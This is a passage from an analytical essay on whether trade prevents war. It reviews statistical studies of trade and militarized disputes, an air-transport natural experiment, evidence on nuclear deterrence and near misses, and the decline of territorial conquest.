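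But the April controls quickly hurt civilian industry. Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets. The October rules on foreign-made goods would also have made it harder to buy through intermediaries, although nobody knows how well China could have enforced them. Grinberg's argument is stronger for weapons, which need less material and can be given priority when stocks are short. The controls more clearly helped China secure a pause in a trade dispute than gave it a way to win a war.

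A chokepoint also tends to become less effective with use, because every threat gives its target a reason to pay for substitutes. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer. A government may therefore prefer to save a chokepoint for an important dispute, or to use it before the other side has finished building its own supply.

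### Whether coercion replaces war

Governments increasingly use economic pressure. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, sorted reports of hostile events between countries into fighting, military posturing, disputes over sanctions and routine diplomacy. When they gave more weight to pairs of countries that trade more, the share of hostility involving sanctions nearly doubled over the past decade. They describe this as a shift from military to economic coercion.

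A growing share doesn't show that sanctions replaced wars. The share can rise if trade disputes multiply while fighting stays the same. Weighting by trade gives a lot of influence to the United States and China, which were not fighting each other before. The number of conflicts between states also rose after 2023. Earlier research by Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo supports replacement more directly. They found that pairs of liberal states had fewer armed disputes than other pairs but more unarmed ones.

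In theory, sanctions can make war more or less likely. Take again the case in which trade worth 0.1 of the prize to each side reduced the chance of war from 25 percent to zero. If one government cuts off that trade, the prospect of losing it no longer deters either side from war. The risk returns to 25 percent unless the cut has taught the other side something that leads it to demand less. A threat to cut trade preserves the restraint as long as the trade continues. Sanctions are therefore dangerous when they remain in force after failing to change the other side's demands.

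Sanctions are more dangerous if the target expects to grow weaker as long as they last. It may prefer to fight while it can, as Japan did in 1941. Sanctions are safer if they come with a demand the target can meet and a believable promise to lift them afterwards. China's suspension of its October controls fits this pattern, since both governments got something and trade resumed.

Sanctions are often milder than they look, because governments protect their own industries. Belgium delayed a ban on Russian diamonds for two years, and the United States still imported Russian palladium in early 2026, according to Grinberg. The remaining trade gives both sides something to lose if they escalate, but it also weakens the pressure that was supposed to make fighting unnecessary.

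### Stalled, and splitting at the edges

Premise 1 is true over the long run, but trade has stopped rising as a share of world output. World trade in goods and services, counted as exports plus imports, reached about 60 percent of world output in 2008 and has since ranged from just over 50 to just over 60 percent. Trade has kept growing in dollars, but on the whole no faster than the world economy.

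The main change is in who trades with whom. Steil notes in *Free Trade Can't Bring Peace* that trade between the United States and China grew fivefold between 2001 and 2016 while their security relations got worse. China's share of American goods imports then fell from more than a fifth in 2017 to about 13 percent in 2024. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, led by Gita Gopinath, estimated in 2024 that trade between countries leaning towards the United States and those leaning towards China had fallen by about 12 percent relative to trade within each group since the invasion of Ukraine. Investment between the groups had fallen by about 20 percent on the same measure.

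Aizenman and colleagues estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. That is little more than 1 percent of world trade in goods, so the losses so far are concentrated between a few countries and do not amount to a general retreat from trade.

Steil, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks, like Mueller, that peace makes trade possible rather than the reverse. He argues that Britain embraced free trade only after it controlled the seas, and that trade after 1945 expanded under American security guarantees. On this view, trade between the blocs is shrinking because those guarantees have weakened, and restoring trade would not address the cause. This history is a good reason not to credit trade with all of Europe's postwar peace. His example of the United States and China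 is weaker, because commercial peace theory predicts that trading partners will avoid war, not that they will trust each other, and these two have not fought as trading partners.

Rivals are now buying less from each other while their trade with everyone else holds up, so each would lose less by fighting the other. This is the pattern that worries Martin and colleagues. Import figures probably exaggerate the change, because some Chinese goods now reach American buyers through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, or as parts in products assembled there. A war that closed Chinese factories would interrupt those supplies too, so it would cost the United States more than the loss of direct imports alone.

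## What studies of trade and conflict have found

In theory, war becomes more likely when rivals trade less. Researchers have tested this for more than forty years by comparing countries that trade a lot with countries that trade little. They test premises 2 and 4 together, because they measure trade and fighting but not the cost of war that is supposed to link them.

### Pairs of states, year by year

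The standard study treats each pair of states in each year as one observation, so France and Germany in 1970 are one and France and Germany in 1971 are another. For each observation, researchers record whether the two states had a militarized dispute, how much they traded, and other facts that might matter, such as the distance between them and whether they were allies. The usual statistical model works with the odds of a dispute, which are the chance of a dispute divided by the chance of none:

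ln(odds of a dispute) = *a* + *b* × trade + *c* × distance + …

If *b* is negative, pairs that trade more have fewer disputes, other things being equal. Disputes are so rare that the odds of one are almost the same as its probability, so if *b* is −0.5, one more unit of trade goes with a risk about 39 percent lower.

This design gives researchers hundreds of thousands of observations instead of a single world history. Its main weakness is that peace also causes trade, because firms avoid markets where they expect trouble. Martin and colleagues found that trade between two states was already below its normal level in the three years before a dispute and took about 17 years to recover. When a pair of states has little trade and many disputes, the disputes may therefore have reduced the trade.

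Geography and politics also affect both trade and conflict, and leaving them out of a model biases the results in opposite directions. Neighbours trade a lot and quarrel a lot, so omitting distance makes trade look more dangerous than it is. Friendly governments also trade a lot but rarely fight, so without a measure of friendship, trade appears to cause peace that has other causes.

### Early findings on both sides

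*The Liberal Peace* (Oneal, Oneal and colleagues, 1996) added trade to an earlier test of the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely fight each other. It covered 1950 to 1985. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) extended this work to nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992.

Oneal and Russett reported that a dispute was 43 percent less likely than in a typical pair of states if both depended economically on their trade with each other. It was 33 percent less likely if the less democratic of the two was one standard deviation more democratic, and 24 percent less likely if they shared many international organizations. Multiplying the three effects gives 0.57 × 0.67 × 0.76 = 0.29, so a pair with all three advantages, much the same combination that Kant had recommended, had a 71 percent lower risk.

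Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that the pairs of states with the closest trade ties had more disputes, not fewer. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and included 14,341 observations, 270 disputes and 14 wars. Martin and colleagues point out that she did not control for the distance between states.

*Measure for Measure* (Gartzke and Li, 2003) traced much of the disagreement to how each side measured trade. Barbieri used trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used it as a share of the country's economy. The two measures can rank the same countries in opposite order. For example, two countries may each have an economy of 100. One trades 10 in total, 5 of it with a neighbour, so the neighbour accounts for 50 percent of its trade, but that trade is worth only 5 percent of its economy. The other trades 80 in total, 20 of it with the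 same neighbour, so the neighbour accounts for only 25 percent of its trade, but that trade is worth 20 percent of its economy.

Countries with a high trade share therefore tend to trade little overall. Gartzke and Li found in the same data that disputes were more common with a higher trade share and less common with greater trade dependence. Dependence measures trade relative to the economy, so it is closer to premise 2, which concerns what a country would lose. The trade share still matters because a country that sells half its exports to one buyer may struggle to replace that buyer.

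### Whether peace causes the trade

The political scientist Nathaniel Beck and two co-authors raised a different problem in 1998. A pair of states that has been at peace for thirty years is less likely to fight this year than a pair that fought last year, regardless of how much each pair trades. When the researchers controlled for the number of years since each pair's last dispute, the effect of trade was no longer statistically significant.

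Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, replied to Beck and Barbieri with data from 1950 to 1992, and again found that trade reduced conflict. They also had a good objection to Beck's control for the length of peace between two states. If trade helps to keep them at peace, the length of that peace is partly a result of trade, and holding it constant removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

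To establish whether changes in trade came before disputes or followed them, a 2001 study tested whether past trade helped to predict disputes better than past disputes alone. It did, especially for disputes in which soldiers died. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that a dispute reduced trade by only about 8 percent, which seemed too little to explain the whole correlation between trade and peace. But prediction is weaker evidence of causation when firms can foresee trouble. If exporters leave a market because they expect a crisis, falling trade will predict the crisis without having caused it.

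The same problem affects newer forecasting methods. The engineer Tshilidzi Marwala reports in *Trade, Not Troops* (United Nations University, 2026) that neural networks trained on more than a century of Correlates of War data relied more on economic interdependence than on military capability or alliances to predict peace. A government could use such a model to spot dangerous relationships, but the model's predictions would not show that more trade would make them safer.

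Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004) estimated two equations together, one for trade and one for conflict, and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) reanalysed the data from this study and another that had reached the same result. They found that one model left distance out of its conflict equation and the other did not adequately control for the size of the countries. Including distance only in the trade equation assumes that distance affects conflict only through trade, which is false for neighbours with a disputed border. After Hegre and colleagues corrected these problems, trade again reduced conflict.

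They also argued that the opposite result makes little sense, because leaders who know that war damages trade should take this into account. That argument is weaker than their statistical one, because leaders may count the loss correctly and still find it small compared with what they hope to win. Keshk and his co-authors replied that the result also depends on how researchers fill gaps in the trade data and which disputes they count.

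### Trade with the rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues tested their prediction that trade with a rival makes war less likely, while trade with other countries makes it more likely. They used 223,788 observations from 1950 to 2000 and counted a dispute if a state displayed force, used force or went to war. To reduce the effect of disputes on their trade measure, they used trade from four years earlier and controlled for whether the two states had fought in each of the previous twenty years.

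They then calculated how the risk in 2000 would have differed for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade assumed for 2000 | Yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual trade | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

By these estimates, thirty years of globalization raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries by about a fifth. Growing trade with each other lowered the risk, but growing trade with other countries raised it by more. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effects were extremely small.

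Martin and colleagues also looked for instruments, which are factors that changed trade but had no other connection with a pair's disputes. One was the lower tariffs that the European Community had offered poor countries since 1971, which increased those countries' trade with the rest of the world. Another was a pair's distance from the world's large markets, since remote countries have fewer alternatives to trading with each other. The results again supported both predictions.

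Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, could not reproduce some of this. Using data from 1976 to 2014, he found the expected pattern when he compared disputes with trade in the same year, but not when he used trade from four years earlier. He also found values such as 5 and 8 in the variable for European tariff preferences, which counts the eligible countries in a pair and so can only be 0, 1 or 2. After he corrected these errors, the instruments no longer worked. His data start and end later, so the different results do not prove the original estimates wrong, but they considerably weaken the case for them.

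Lee and Pyun disagree with Martin and colleagues about trade with the rest of the world. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), the two economists analysed 243,225 observations from the same half-century and found that such trade promotes peace, as does trade between two states. Both studies find that trade between two states prevents more conflict if they are neighbours than if they are distant, and that global openness does less to promote peace between neighbours than between distant states. It remains unsettled whether global openness slightly reduces conflict between neighbours or increases it.

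### Markets, shared interests and alliances

Democracies tend to trade with one another, so researchers may credit trade with some of the peace that comes from democracy, or democracy with some that comes from trade. The political scientist Erik Gartzke doubted that either was the main cause of peace. In *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000), he used votes in the United Nations General Assembly to measure how similar two governments' interests were, and argued that democracies fight each other less because they have less to fight about. Oneal and Russett replied that democracy makes governments vote alike.

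Gartzke went further in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), arguing that free markets, economic development and shared interests explain the peace among democracies, and that democracy has no separate effect once a model includes them. Gartzke and colleagues had already noted that global capital markets are much larger than trade in goods and services, so studies that measure only trade miss much of what connects states. The political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that democracy does have a separate effect once problems in Gartzke's statistical model are corrected.

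Martin and colleagues' estimates give Gartzke some support. They compared each pair of states with itself over time and found fewer disputes when the pair's UN votes became more alike, but no detectable change when its combined level of democracy rose. However, they measured democracy by adding the two countries' scores, while the democratic peace applies only when both are democratic.

Trade may also make war less likely through its effect on alliances. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014), the economists Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei model a world in which countries can add or drop allies. Without trade, an alliance takes resources to maintain and brings little benefit in peacetime, so countries drop allies until one of them becomes vulnerable to attack. Trade gives them a reason to keep more allies and to defend them. In this model, trade prevents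 war even between countries that don't trade with each other, because each has partners that would come to its aid.

Jackson and Nei found that the rate of war per pair of countries after 1950 was about a tenth of the earlier rate, while trade rose from 5–12 percent of output before 1960 to 12–25 percent afterwards. They warn that many other things changed over the same period. Their measure divides by the number of pairs, which exaggerates the decline. After controlling for other differences between pairs, Oneal and Russett found that allies were no less likely than other states to have disputes with each other. This does not show whether alliances deter outsiders.

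### Cheaper flights as a natural experiment

*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that trade itself reduces conflict. Using data from 1962 to 2014, it estimates that doubling trade cuts the risk of militarized conflict by about 30 percent. The estimate relies on improvements in air transport, which increased trade between some countries much more than between others for reasons that had little to do with their political relations.

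Better aircraft shortened the effective distance between countries most where the air route was much shorter than the sea route. CSIS gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, which are about 14,000 kilometres apart by sea and less than 3,000 by air. Better aircraft cut the effective distance between them by nearly 80 percent. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so the change made little difference to them.

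The economist James Feyrer developed this kind of comparison to study trade and income. It works in four steps.

1. Measure the shortest sea route and the direct air route between every two countries. Both are facts of geography.
2. Estimate, separately for each year, how strongly each distance affects trade. As aircraft improve, trade follows air distance more closely and sea distance less closely.
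3. Use these estimates to predict each pair's trade from the two distances alone. The prediction grows fastest for pairs with a long sea route and a short flight.
4. Compare the pairs whose predicted trade grew most with the rest, and see whether their risk of conflict fell more.

The equation behind the prediction, as it appears in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025), is

ln(trade) = *β*sea × ln(sea distance) + *β*air × ln(air distance) + constants

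where the two *β*s change every year but are the same for all pairs. One set of constants removes whatever is permanent about a pair, such as a shared border or a colonial past. Others remove whatever affects all of a country's trade in a given year, such as a recession. A quarrel between two particular countries cannot influence their predicted trade, because the prediction uses only their distances and a worldwide trend. This solves most of the problem of peace causing trade.

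The last step divides the change in conflict by the change in trade. Suppose that better aircraft increased trade by 41 percent more in pairs with long sea detours than in other pairs, and reduced their yearly risk of conflict by 0.075 percentage points more. Two successive increases of 41 percent double trade, so doubling trade would cut the risk by 0.15 points. If the risk began at 0.5 percent a year, it would fall to 0.35 percent, a 30 percent reduction.

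Feng and colleagues tested the result with another change in air transport. In 1985 the Soviet Union began to open its airspace to more foreign flights, which shortened the trip between Western Europe and East Asia and increased trade between them. CSIS reports that this test gave the same result. Feng and colleagues also found that more trade made governments less likely to regard each other as rivals and made conflicts less intense.

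### What could undermine the estimate

The method works only if cheaper air transport affected conflict solely through trade. But planes also carry people. *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, a study of the opening of Soviet airspace, estimates that the cost of business travel accounts for about 85 percent of the decline in trade with distance. The same flights carried diplomats, students and tourists, who may have improved relations even where trade hardly grew. In that case the estimated effect of trade includes some of the effect of personal contact.

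Better aircraft also carry soldiers and weapons. If they made it easier to threaten distant countries, they raised the risk of conflict between the same pairs of countries whose trade grew, and trade reduces conflict more than the estimate suggests. Nobody has measured how far these two errors cancel out.

Politics may also have changed at the same time as air transport. Feng and colleagues found the largest effects in East and Southeast Asia, with China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines ranking highest. South Korea, Thailand and the Philippines had sent troops to the Vietnam War, which ended in 1975, and China began its market reforms a few years later. The method removes worldwide trends and much of what was particular to each country, but it cannot fully separate the effects of a regional peace settlement from those of a regional boom in air freight. The opening of Soviet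 airspace was also a political decision, although Western Europe and East Asia did not make it.

Air freight mostly carries light, valuable goods, so the estimate may not apply to oil, gas or grain. *The Ties that Bind* (Wesseler, 2024) reviews research which found that trade prevents conflict less reliably when it consists of commodities an army can seize, and that oil reserves near a border make war more likely.

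Other studies that used air and sea distances disagree about whether trade makes governments friendlier. Wesseler measured dependence as the fall in a country's real wages if trade with one partner stopped. He found that a one standard deviation increase in dependence brought a pair of countries 0.76 standard deviations closer in political alignment, while an earlier study with a different measure of dependence had found 0.09. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* found no detectable effect of trade on alignment. The finding that trade reduces rivalry is therefore less secure than the finding that it reduces conflict, and does not independently confirm it.

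### What 30 percent means for a rare event

A 30 percent reduction in a small risk is a small change in absolute terms. Among 1,000 pairs of states that each have a 0.5 percent chance of conflict in a year, about 5 will have a conflict that year. If trade in every pair doubles, the number falls to about 3.5. Over fifty years, the chance that a given pair has at least one conflict falls from 22 to 16 percent.

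If doubling trade multiplies the risk by 0.7, halving it multiplies the risk by 1/0.7, an increase of 43 percent. At the same rate, the 12 percent fall in trade between the American-leaning and Chinese-leaning groups of countries would raise the risk for an average pair by about 7 percent, from 0.5 to 0.53 percent a year. For two nuclear powers, avoiding even such a small increase could be worth a great deal of money.

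Only 90 of the 1,178 disputes in Ito's data were wars. The data contain 267,344 observations, so the yearly risk was 0.44 percent for any dispute and about 0.034 percent for war. If trade prevented wars and lesser disputes equally well, doubling it would reduce the yearly risk of war to about 0.024 percent. The evidence for that assumption is thin. When Martin and colleagues counted only wars, the estimated effects were in the same direction, but the peaceful effect of trade with the rival was only marginally significant.

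### Democracies and everyone else

Feng and colleagues estimate an average over all pairs of countries, which may hide large differences between pairs. Ito separated pairs by type of government and found that trade was associated with fewer disputes mainly when both countries were democracies. The association was weaker when only one was a democracy, and he found none between two authoritarian states.

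Ito explains this with elections. In a democracy, firms and consumers who would lose from a war can vote the government out, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no such election. This is close to Kant's argument about rulers who bear none of the burdens of war. If Ito is right, trade and democracy are complementary explanations, since trade prevents war by giving voters something to protect.

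Ito also found a smaller effect. Doubling trade between two democracies was associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the yearly chance of a dispute, roughly a tenth of the average risk in his data. The results hardly changed when he left out oil and gas or disputes that lasted three years or more. But he compared each pair of countries with itself over time and used earlier trade, without an instrumental variable, so friendlier relations between democracies could still explain some of the link.

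The two studies conflict most clearly over East Asia. China was never a democracy during these years, and the other four countries at the top of Feng and colleagues' list all spent at least a decade under military or authoritarian rule. The studies may disagree because Ito's data begin in 1976, after the Vietnam War and much of the region's decline in conflict. That would also fit the suspicion that the end of the war explains some of the effect that Feng and colleagues credit to trade.

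Feng and colleagues have the better method for showing that trade causes peace, but Ito's question is more useful to anyone worried about the United States and China or about Russia and its neighbours. No published study has combined the two by estimating the effect of cheaper air transport separately for democracies and autocracies. Until one does, 30 percent is a reasonable estimate for an average pair of states, though probably too high for a pair that includes an authoritarian state.

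### From pairs of states to the whole world

World history shows no simple link between trade and peace. Thoenig notes that trade and military conflict both increased in the late nineteenth century and both declined between the world wars. After 1945 trade grew while conflict per pair of states fell. After 1990 trade grew sharply, but conflict did not clearly become rarer. Since 1960, world trade and military spending as shares of output have moved in opposite directions. This fits better with the view that trade promotes peace, although the end of the Cold War could explain much of it.

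These facts are consistent with the estimates for pairs. Feng and colleagues compare pairs with one another, so they can show that France and Japan became safer as a pair relative to Germany and Norway, but not what happened to the average, because the method removes anything that affected all pairs equally. If trade with other countries makes a government readier to fight its neighbour, as Martin and colleagues believe, every pair could have the benefits that Feng and colleagues measure while the total number of conflicts stayed the same.

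Most trade takes place between countries that were never likely to fight. Doubling trade between Canada and Belgium would barely reduce the risk of war. Iran and Israel have a serious quarrel, but they trade almost nothing. Trade's effect on the worldwide risk of war depends on whether it grows between the few dozen pairs of countries with serious quarrels, and firms have good reason to avoid doing business between such countries.

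Pairs of states are not independent of one another. The First World War enters the data as dozens of separate conflicts, although most of them would not have happened without the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Estimates from such data cannot show how trade affects the chance that a local war draws in other states, which is how the largest wars develop.

The estimates for pairs of countries can still be used to check how much trade could explain. The number of interstate conflicts rose fourfold between 2023 and 2025. If doubling trade cuts the risk of conflict by 30 percent, trade between the countries concerned would have had to fall by about 93 percent to cause that rise by itself. Trade in general did not fall by anywhere near that much, so the increase must have come mainly from other causes.

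## Which costs of force have risen, and for whom

Lost trade would be only a small part of the cost of a large war, about a tenth in Mayer and colleagues' estimate for the United States and China. If rising costs have made war rarer, most of the rise must have come from other sources. Those in Premise 3 are destructive weapons and populations that resist occupation. Other writers add international law and public unwillingness to accept deaths. None of these costs has risen equally for every government.

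### Nuclear weapons and the meaning of victory

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear weapons discourage any war that might lead to their use, because they make its cost seem "frighteningly high". He saw little reason for states to fight if they "can't win much and might lose everything". Governments that expect to lose little in a war are careless, he wrote, as Britain and France were when they blundered into the Crimean War in 1854. He thought Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more careful in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

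In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons raise the cost of fighting and also make overconfidence less harmful, because two governments that disagree about who would win a conventional campaign can still agree that neither would survive a nuclear one. A state that can retaliate also has less need of buffer land, such as the territory Stalin wanted from Finland in 1939. But a rival's effort to acquire nuclear weapons can cause a war. Waltz accepted that a nuclear-armed state may be tempted to destroy a hostile country's arsenal while it is still small, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 to keep it from building nuclear weapons.

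Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that nuclear weapons mainly changed who suffers in a war. Earlier wars could ruin the loser and leave the winner better off. Once both sides have weapons that would survive a first strike, a government can defeat its enemy's army and still lose its own cities.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whose 1986 essay popularised the phrase "the long peace", listed nuclear weapons as one cause among several. Another was bipolarity, the concentration of power in the United States and the Soviet Union. Waltz also thought bipolarity favoured peace, because each side always knew who its main opponent was. Bipolarity ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the great powers have still not fought a major war against each other. That suggests nuclear weapons mattered more than bipolarity,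 but a lasting change in attitudes to war would explain the continued peace equally well.

Mueller prefers that explanation and thinks the weapons had nothing to deter. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found in the archives that the Soviet alliance's war plans all assumed an attack by NATO. But Soviet planners knew that the United States had the bomb, so their plans cannot show what they would have wanted without it. Mueller replies that the burden of proof lies with those who credit deterrence, since the Soviet Union had just endured one catastrophic war and had little reason to risk another. The Cuban crisis fits neither account neatly, because nuclear weapons made both leaders cautious but Soviet missiles in Cuba were also the subject of the dispute.

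### Whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states and estimated that war was about 2.7 million times less likely when both had nuclear weapons. He found that war was more likely when only one did.

Bell and Miller (2013) traced that number to a computational error. Rauchhaus's data had no war between two nuclear-armed states, and a standard model cannot sensibly estimate the odds of an event that never occurs. The best-fitting odds are zero, so the software lowers its estimate towards zero until it stops at an arbitrary tiny value. Using a method that avoids this problem, Bell and Miller found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

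Lieutenant Colonel Robert Steward, an American officer, pointed out in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* that "not significantly" covers a very wide range here. The result also depends on whether the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil counts as a war, a classification determined by about 100 battle deaths.

| Kargil | Odds of war for non-nuclear pairs, relative to nuclear pairs | 95 percent range |
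|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.6 times | 0.09 to 30 times |
| Counted as a war | 0.47 times | 0.08 to 3 times |

If Kargil is left out, the data are compatible with nuclear weapons making war 30 times less likely or 11 times more likely.

The data provide little evidence on whether nuclear weapons prevent war between states that both have them, as a rough calculation shows. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and they form 36 pairs. The years since 1949 in which both members of a pair had the weapons add up to about 1,700. The average risk of war in Ito's data is about 0.034 percent a year per pair, so 1,700 years at that rate would produce about 0.6 wars. A record of no wars, or only Kargil, would therefore be expected even if the weapons had no effect.

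But nuclear-armed pairs include some of the most hostile in the world. If their risk of war without the weapons had been ten times the average, they would probably have fought about six wars, and the chance of one or none would have been about 2 percent. The case for deterrence depends on how likely these states would have been to fight without the bomb, which no dataset can measure. Bell and Miller suggest that the risk may have been low anyway, because conventional war between great powers is very costly and most nuclear-armed states are far apart.

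The evidence that nuclear weapons protect their owners is somewhat better. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data and criticised their analysis for including irrelevant pairs of states and not controlling enough for lasting differences between pairs. Using different methods, it found that nuclear-armed states were less often the targets of military disputes.

Nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina from attacking nuclear-armed states or their territories. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) explains such attacks by the costs that a nuclear strike would impose on the state that ordered it. A weaker state can exploit those costs by keeping its aims too limited to justify a strike, as Egypt did in 1973 when it crossed the Suez Canal but did not try to destroy Israel.

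Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other on a limited scale. In May 2025, India and Pakistan used airstrikes, drones and cyber attacks against each other, which the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* calls a major escalation. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. Nuclear weapons may therefore have moved some of the violence to other countries.

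### Near misses and the limits of one history

Even if nuclear weapons have prevented wars, deterrence could still fail. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, listed 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when someone might have used nuclear weapons. In 1979 the American air defence command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. On several occasions, individuals prevented a disaster by breaking protocol. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, describe four Soviet submarines that sailed for the Atlantic in October 1962 with authority to launch a nuclear attack on their own.

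Experts dispute what counts as a near miss and whether some of these cases were close calls, as Chatham House (2022) acknowledges. Steward counts only three crises in which nuclear war was a credible danger: Cuba, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and Kargil. He shows that three peaceful endings prove little about the risk, because even if each crisis had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of surviving all three would have been 73 percent. The same calculation applies to the longer list.

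| Risk of nuclear use in each case | Chance of escaping all 3 | Chance of escaping all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 88% |
| 5% | 86% | 51% |
| 10% | 73% | 25% |
| 20% | 51% | 5% |

The full list makes a risk of about 20 percent or more per case implausible, but even it does not rule out smaller risks. Researchers can also study only a history in which nuclear war did not happen. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) thinks this bias has affected most scholarship on the subject.

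Forecasters have not done much better. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight people with excellent track records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

Even a small probability of nuclear war matters because the losses would be so large. Suppose that nuclear weapons prevent one war on the scale of the Second World War every century, saving about 65 million military and civilian lives. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, the weapons save lives on average only if such a war happens less than about once every 770 years. The record since 1945 cannot show that nuclear war is that rare.

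Nuclear weapons can also reduce the cost of war for the state that has them. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops at Kherson, there was a 50 percent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said such fears were part of the reason the United States was reluctant to supply long-range weapons. Russia's arsenal thus made it riskier for others to help Ukraine, which reduced the cost of the invasion for Russia. This is an exception to premise 5, because the same weapons that deter wars between great powers can make it easier for a great power to wage war on a weaker neighbour.

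### What a conqueror can still take

Brooks thought international supply chains had made advanced economies less rewarding to conquer. In his work on the capitalist peace, Gartzke argued more broadly that as countries grow richer, they depend more on skills and capital than on land, and buying raw materials becomes cheaper than seizing and garrisoning the places that produce them. He added that wealth lets states project force further, so rich countries may stop fighting over land but still fight over other governments' policies.

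In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied occupations including Germany's in Western Europe, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and found that a ruthless conqueror could extract a great deal from an industrial society. Germany financed a substantial part of its war effort from France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Modern economies concentrate wealth in factories, banks and tax offices, which an occupier can supervise, and railways and telephones help the occupier as well as the resistance. Most people kept working because they needed wages and feared reprisals. These cases are strong evidence against Angell's claim that a conqueror cannot profit, but they come from before 1990, when fewer factories depended on the foreign suppliers that Brooks had in mind.

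Occupation has also become harder where the population resists. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, argues that conquest once required only defeating an army, whereas an invader now has to subdue a people that nationalism or religion can mobilize. Outside help to the resistance makes occupation harder still, as American Stinger missiles did for Soviet forces in Afghanistan. But the difficulty varies greatly. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little fighting and faced little armed resistance there for years afterwards. A government can occupy a place fairly easily if it is willing to use mass repression or if many people there are sympathetic.

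Lebow studied 88 uses of force between states since 1945 and found identifiable economic motives in very few of them. If few governments fought for wealth, making conquest less profitable would have prevented few wars. But wars for profit may have become rare because they stopped being profitable, which would leave mostly wars fought for other reasons in the record.

### Smaller seizures and the law against conquest

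A 2020 study by the political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole countries have become very rare since 1945, but attempts to seize small parts of them have not. Before 1945, states that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concluded that governments still try to change borders but avoid seizures likely to cause a war. He sees the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline, not its cause.

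The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro give law a larger role in *The Internationalists* (2017). They date the change to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. Before the pact, a conqueror gained legal title to what he took, and a neutral country that imposed sanctions on one side broke its duty of impartiality. Afterwards, conquest gave no title and other countries could lawfully punish the aggressor. They calculate that an average state's chance of losing territory to conquest was 1.33 percent a year between 1816 and 1928, or about once in 75 years, and 0.17 percent a year after 1948, or about once in 590 years.

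The obvious objection to crediting the Kellogg-Briand Pact with reducing conquest is that the Second World War began only eleven years later. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors returned most of the land that states had seized since 1928, but not land seized earlier. Their figures cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of nuclear weapons, American power and decolonization, which came at about the same time. The arrival of many small new countries also explains part of the fall in their figures, as it does for rates per pair of states.

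Fazal, who argued that battle deaths have fallen partly because medicine improved, found a similar pattern in the survival of states. She calculates that a state disappeared about once every three years between 1816 and 1945, often because another state conquered it. Since 1945 such violent state deaths have almost stopped. She attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest that the United States supported, but she notes that the norm also makes powerful states more likely to replace the government of a country they cannot annex, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

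Mueller wrote in 2021 that only Iraq, in Kuwait in 1990, had tried to absorb the whole territory of another United Nations member. Russia invaded Ukraine the next year and declared four Ukrainian provinces annexed that September. The United Nations General Assembly condemned the annexation by 143 votes to 5. Nearly all governments still refuse to recognize it, so Hathaway and Shapiro are right that conquest no longer brings legal title. But Russia kept most of the land it had taken, so non-recognition is a weak deterrent to a government that cares more about holding territory than about legal title.

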